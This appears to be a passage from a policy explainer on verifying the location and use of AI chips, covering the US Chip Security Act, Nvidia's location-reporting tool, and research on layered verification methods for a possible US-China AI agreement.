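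They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. By these criteria, companies could not rely solely on the mail-in inspections that CNAS had suggested in 2023.

The CSET researchers then modelled the cost of the two remaining methods and how many diverted chips each would probably detect. Timed signals did at least as well per dollar as the other method in all of the millions of scenarios they simulated. The result is more robust than a single estimate because the scenarios covered a wide range of assumptions. However, the simulations compared only two methods, and the better one could still miss most of the smuggled chips.

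IAPS estimated that a worldwide network of timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if it covered a million chips. The servers could test every chip repeatedly. If 10,000 of those chips were missing, 230 random inspections would probably reveal that some were gone, but would identify only two or three of them. This rough comparison overstates the gap, because inspectors who visit a data centre can count all its chips at once. They still have to travel there, and to return if they want to know whether the chips have moved.

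Feldgoise and colleagues nevertheless warn that timed signals have serious limitations. They see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. They do not expect location checks to end smuggling. Checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

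The researchers recommend that BIS initially accept any method meeting all four criteria. The Chip Security Act is similarly flexible but accepts more methods, including company declarations if Commerce is satisfied that the company has secure control of its chips. These declarations are only as reliable as the records and people behind them. Nvidia's tool is sold partly as inventory software, a category that failed CSET's security test, but it also uses timed signals, which passed. Which category fits the tool better depends on how hard it is for a customer to falsify its location readings.

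### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026, the month of the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives working with him on the technical questions had responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

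Foster's recollection of what Nvidia's staff told him would be weak evidence on its own, because he is a cosponsor of the bill. But Nvidia has since required customers to use a tool that reports the location of its chips, so the company evidently thinks that some form of location check works well enough for real data centres. This supports what Foster and independent experts said in 2025, before Nvidia had announced any such tool.

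The association's objection is still partly reasonable. The association represents many companies, and a check that works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips may not work on older chips or another manufacturer's. "Untested" was also fair if it meant that nobody had shown how the checks would perform against smugglers trying to defeat them. Nobody has publicly shown this for Fleet Intelligence either. Software that works for cooperative customers could fail against someone who has extracted a chip's key.

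The claim that the bill is infeasible is harder to defend, because every version requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The March text added that companies need comply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer whose chips could not answer timed signals might instead use inspections or, if it qualified, a declaration. Auditors already know how to count computers, though these alternatives could be expensive, especially for a company with customers in dozens of countries. The stronger criticism of the redrafted bill is that the checks may catch few smugglers because too many companies choose the easier options.

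### What was left of the 2024 designs

The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software kept the parts of the earlier designs that require the least new engineering. The comparison below covers every version of the bill published from May 2025 to June 2026.

| Earlier proposal | Chip Security Act | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Permitted, not required | Identifies each chip |
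| Delay-based location verification | One of several ways to comply | Estimates where the chip is |
| Inspections | One of several ways to comply | Supplies information for BIS audits |
| Chip registry | Commerce may keep one for exported chips | Keeps an inventory for each customer |
| Evidence about a chip's work | In the first study, then removed | Not part of the reported BIS audits |
| Operating licence | Possible result of the first study, until a redraft removed the subject | None |
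| Fixed set of chips | Never mentioned | None |
| Better market access for secure chips | Commerce may recommend looser controls | None |

CNAS's 2024 security module would have prevented a chip with outdated firmware from running. The bill does not require this, and the clause on kill switches would make it difficult to interpret the law as requiring it. RAND's two main ideas, the expiring licence and the fixed set, are absent from both the bill and Nvidia's software. The remaining measures can give the government information about a chip but cannot limit what its owner does with it.

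The bill contains a much weaker version of the market reward that CNAS proposed. It only calls for Commerce to consider incentives and tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms deserve more flexible export rules, and it doesn't promise access to foreign markets in advance. A manufacturer could build the feature and receive no reward, much as with the exemption BIS suggested in 2023.

The registry is the part most relevant to a treaty. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department should be required to keep one because its records could later help inspectors verify an international agreement. But the June amendment exempts chips in the United States from all its requirements. China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty under which inspectors knew where Chinese chips were but had no comparable record of American ones.

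Foster has said that in the new year he will introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. These requirements are close to the half of his May 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

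## Renewed work on verifying international agreements, 2024 to 2026

While Congress debated how to find smuggled chips, researchers were still working out how rival states could check each other's AI development. Shavit's 2023 scheme relied on firmware that records what a chip is doing. By 2025, researchers were putting less weight on the chip itself and more on inspectors, measuring devices attached to the hardware, and data centre workers.

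### Inspectors in place of chip features

Scher and Thiergart wrote their November 2024 report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They asked how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement. They assumed that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they wanted verification to make violations hundreds of times harder. Slowing a forbidden training run 100-fold, for example, would stretch it from three months to 25 years.

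Scher and Thiergart judged that existing chips were probably not secure enough against such an opponent. The H100 contains a secret key that could be used to sign a report of the chip's location, but it was unclear how well Nvidia had protected the key. Better chips would take at least two more years, but inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras straight away if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart thought such access could often make up for missing technology.

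One method Scher and Thiergart favoured adapts RAND's fixed set, with pods of perhaps 128 chips joined only by slow connections. RAND had wanted manufacturers to build the limit into new chips. Their method would instead use networking equipment, with cameras and inspectors to confirm that nobody had changed the wiring. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, a limit this strict would let text through but might prevent permitted services from producing images or video.

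Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a chip's power use. A state could easily fool a simple test, for instance by running its training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested that inspectors first read the code for an approved job and record how much power it draws. After that, they would need only the power readings and could investigate if the pattern changed.

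Another possibility is a chip that can run models but not train them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that firms such as Groq now sell chips specialised for inference, but that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. A chip meant for a treaty would have to be designed to be bad at training.

Other researchers still saw a large role for chip features. In May 2025 O'Gara and colleagues proposed using them to verify how a developer had trained a model, which chips it had connected and where the chips were, and to enforce licences if the risks became serious enough. Chips take years to change, so they wanted researchers to develop the tools early and governments to decide whether to use them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), published the next month, also presented computing hardware as a point where verification could work. In *Verification methods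 for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) had divided methods into those that depend on hardware, those that need a suspected country's permission, and those, such as satellite surveillance, that need little or no permission.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed of these studies is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from July 2025. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and limited themselves to AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. For work on that scale, an inspector has to answer four questions:

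1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the developer's known data centres do anything else?
4. Does the developer have other chips that it hasn't declared?

A party that wants to cheat on an agreement needs only one way to avoid detection. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, it would do better to build the hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore want several largely independent ways, or "layers", of answering each verification question.

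| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of models, data and code | Hard to secure, and may require new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The most revealing taps require redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Leaves a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
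| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The first layer would provide the most direct evidence, because inspectors using any other layer would have to infer from outside what the chip was doing. The chip's approved software would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data had produced which model. A developer might delete a certificate to hide a job, so the chip could also keep a count of certificates in secure storage. If the count was 41 and the developer produced 40 certificates, the inspectors would know that one was missing.

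Baker and colleagues nevertheless doubt that existing chips are secure enough, partly because of the industry's record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for secure start-up and confidential computing. Several of the experts wanted chips to have a region reserved for security, but Nvidia's chips use a processor that also handles other tasks. Nvidia also had no programme to pay outsiders who found flaws.

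Better engineering could fix much of that, but verifying a treaty is harder because the chip's designer may be working for the country under inspection. Commercial security usually assumes that the designer is honest. Inspectors would have to take sample chips apart layer by layer, scan them under an electron microscope and compare them with the published design. The manufacturer usually could not repair any hardware flaw they found, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also say that existing features might be good enough.

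Network taps and sensors avoid some of this because engineers can add them to insecure chips, and both sides can examine the designs first. The best place for a tap would be the links between individual chips, but those carry terabytes a second and use proprietary technology. Links between servers are easier to reach but reveal less. At about 100 gigabytes a second, recording all their traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap would keep only random samples. It would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

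Sensors could help inspectors account for a data centre's time. They would measure how long the chips were active and compare this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, which can range from under 1% to around 90%. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for 30 days. That is 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. But if the developer had secretly reached 50%, the run would have taken only 5.6 million, leaving 1.6 million chip-hours, enough to train five models the size of Chinchilla.

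Inspectors could guard against this by assuming 50% for everyone, but an honest developer that managed only 40% could not then account for almost a quarter of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers run their chips more efficiently, which would be good for business but might also give a rival technology. The researchers accept that sensors are best suited to an agreement that can tolerate some undeclared work.

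Employees could provide evidence much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large violation might have many witnesses. Employees could routinely visit an office controlled by the inspectors, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. On a supervised computer there, they could read the company's declarations about their own work and point out anything false. They might also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers, since planting a flaw in a chip takes accomplices too. A government could still restrict a violation to a small, loyal group, and that will become easier as AI does more of the engineering.

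The sensors would be expensive to deploy. Precise measurements might require one for every chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would cost less but leave a larger margin of error. Research funding was small by comparison. Apart from Longview Philanthropy's 2025 round, Baker and colleagues cite only $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG in 2024.

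Baker and colleagues recommended building and piloting the devices, then having the best available experts attack them, and only then manufacturing them in quantity. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, Harack and colleagues were more specific about timing. They concluded that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special-purpose devices installed there. Their report had contributors from MIRI, CNAS and IAPS, so the organisations behind the main export-control proposals were also involved in treaty research. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, likewise proposes equipment that could be fitted to existing hardware in rival states.

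### Two ways to rank the methods

By 2026 researchers had enough proposals to start classifying them. Ansari graded 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they were to working, using the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Rating | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records |
| Near-term | Only engineering remains | Identity checks on people renting chips |
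| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Some hardware modifications |

Ansari gave some mechanisms two ratings because their effectiveness depends on whether operators try to evade them. In data centres whose operators cooperate, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody had systematically tested it against operators who were disguising their work, so Ansari rated a version that could withstand such evasion as only near-term.

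Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature: on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware. On CNAS's estimates of development and adoption times, work that began when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warned that by around then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for the mechanisms to be practical.

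In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a violation could be before each enforcement method stopped working, which they call the method's "breaking point". They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. Of the eight treaty proposals they compared, seven included on-site inspectors and seven included a register of chip locations, but only four included verification by the chip itself.

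They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the rest, about 3.4 million belonged to small companies or unknown owners, not counting chips attributed to China. Finding the chips also requires knowing which buildings they are in, and Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

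Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in about 290 days. A site barely large enough for satellites to find could therefore exceed even a fairly generous limit within a year. Smaller sites will also matter as algorithms improve.

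Ansari disagrees most with Koopmanschap and Barten about monitored chips. Ansari thinks the tools for controlling them are years away. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part technically solvable now, because inspectors with access to a building can, as a last resort, cut its power. That is enough for an agreement whose members would accept such power cuts. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be severe if a shutdown cut off hospitals and businesses. An agreement that keeps permitted AI services running needs the unfinished technology on Ansari's list, and both kinds of agreement depend on finding the chips first.

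### A negotiated slowdown

These questions became more urgent in 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced new government talks on AI as a formal outcome of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington issued no matching statement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that on 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use a September meeting to gain time for work on controlling AI, and to follow the meeting with a joint statement from the presidents.

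The developers had asked for help with pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Limits on this are harder to check than limits on large training runs, because such systems work mostly by inference and can test ideas on small models. The 128-chip pods would therefore do little to slow them. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were running, and the layers that might provide it are largely untested.

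An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, proposes a simpler first step. Because data centres and their power supplies are visible, an agreement could require operators to hand over logs of how their computers had been used. Later, hardware could prove how it had been used without revealing the training process. The article cites as a precedent the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground tests because checking them would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly limit the largest training runs at known sites and omit inference or small clusters because nobody could agree on how to check them.

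Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere took up the problem together on 24 November. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation to examine what the two countries could realistically do. They would turn a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim, then verify it by one of three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. They also consider how to do the research so that both sides trust the results, since neither country would accept a device designed entirely by the other. They are cautious about how soon any of this could work, because the mechanisms vary in maturity and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and the involvement of officials and companies.

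### Whether export-control features help a treaty

The main argument that export controls help a future treaty is that both would use some of the same technology, such as chip registries and remote attestation. O'Gara and colleagues expect that location checks could eventually support agreements to keep advanced chips away from anyone who doesn't follow responsible standards. Export controls also give governments and chipmakers a reason to pay for developing this technology before any treaty exists.

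Export controls might make a treaty easier to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping chips concentrated in a few countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on AI chips. In those three, the treaty's members would share the controls as a common policy, which China would presumably find easier to accept than controls aimed at China.

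Better verification could also give the United States something to offer. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the United States would have less need to withhold chips if it could see how exported ones were being used. They add that it might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. A location check alone wouldn't provide that confidence.

The opposing argument is that China will come to see chip security features as instruments of American policy. China's regulator has already cited American tracking proposals when questioning Nvidia about the H20. O'Gara and colleagues write that governments could deactivate chips found in export-controlled countries, and they want rules for large-scale computing "agreed by democratic nations". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would have to obey rules written by others. The H20 dispute alone cannot show how much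 damage this suspicion has done.

A treaty could use much of the same hardware as an export-control scheme, but give the country under inspection far less to fear by changing who holds the keys. Under export controls, an American manufacturer signs the firmware and the US government receives the warnings. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could cancel the manufacturer's key and give a chosen inspectorate the authority to approve software. They also describe a licensing scheme in which a country's own designated chips approve its licences. The other side would monitor every request and so learn which chips were active, but could not switch any of them off.

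The United States might also no longer want a treaty if its export controls worked well. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that strong controls, along with very good security for model weights, might let it govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, instead see pressure as a way to reach a deal. They argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual one. Chip controls are an obvious way to make that threat, and location checks would make it more credible. But the threat helps only if China believes that the United States would accept limits too.

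Features in American chips will also cover a smaller share of AI chips as China makes more of its own. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, but American inspectors would have as much reason to distrust Huawei's version as Chinese inspectors would have to distrust Nvidia's. Taps and sensors that both sides had examined could go on either country's chips.
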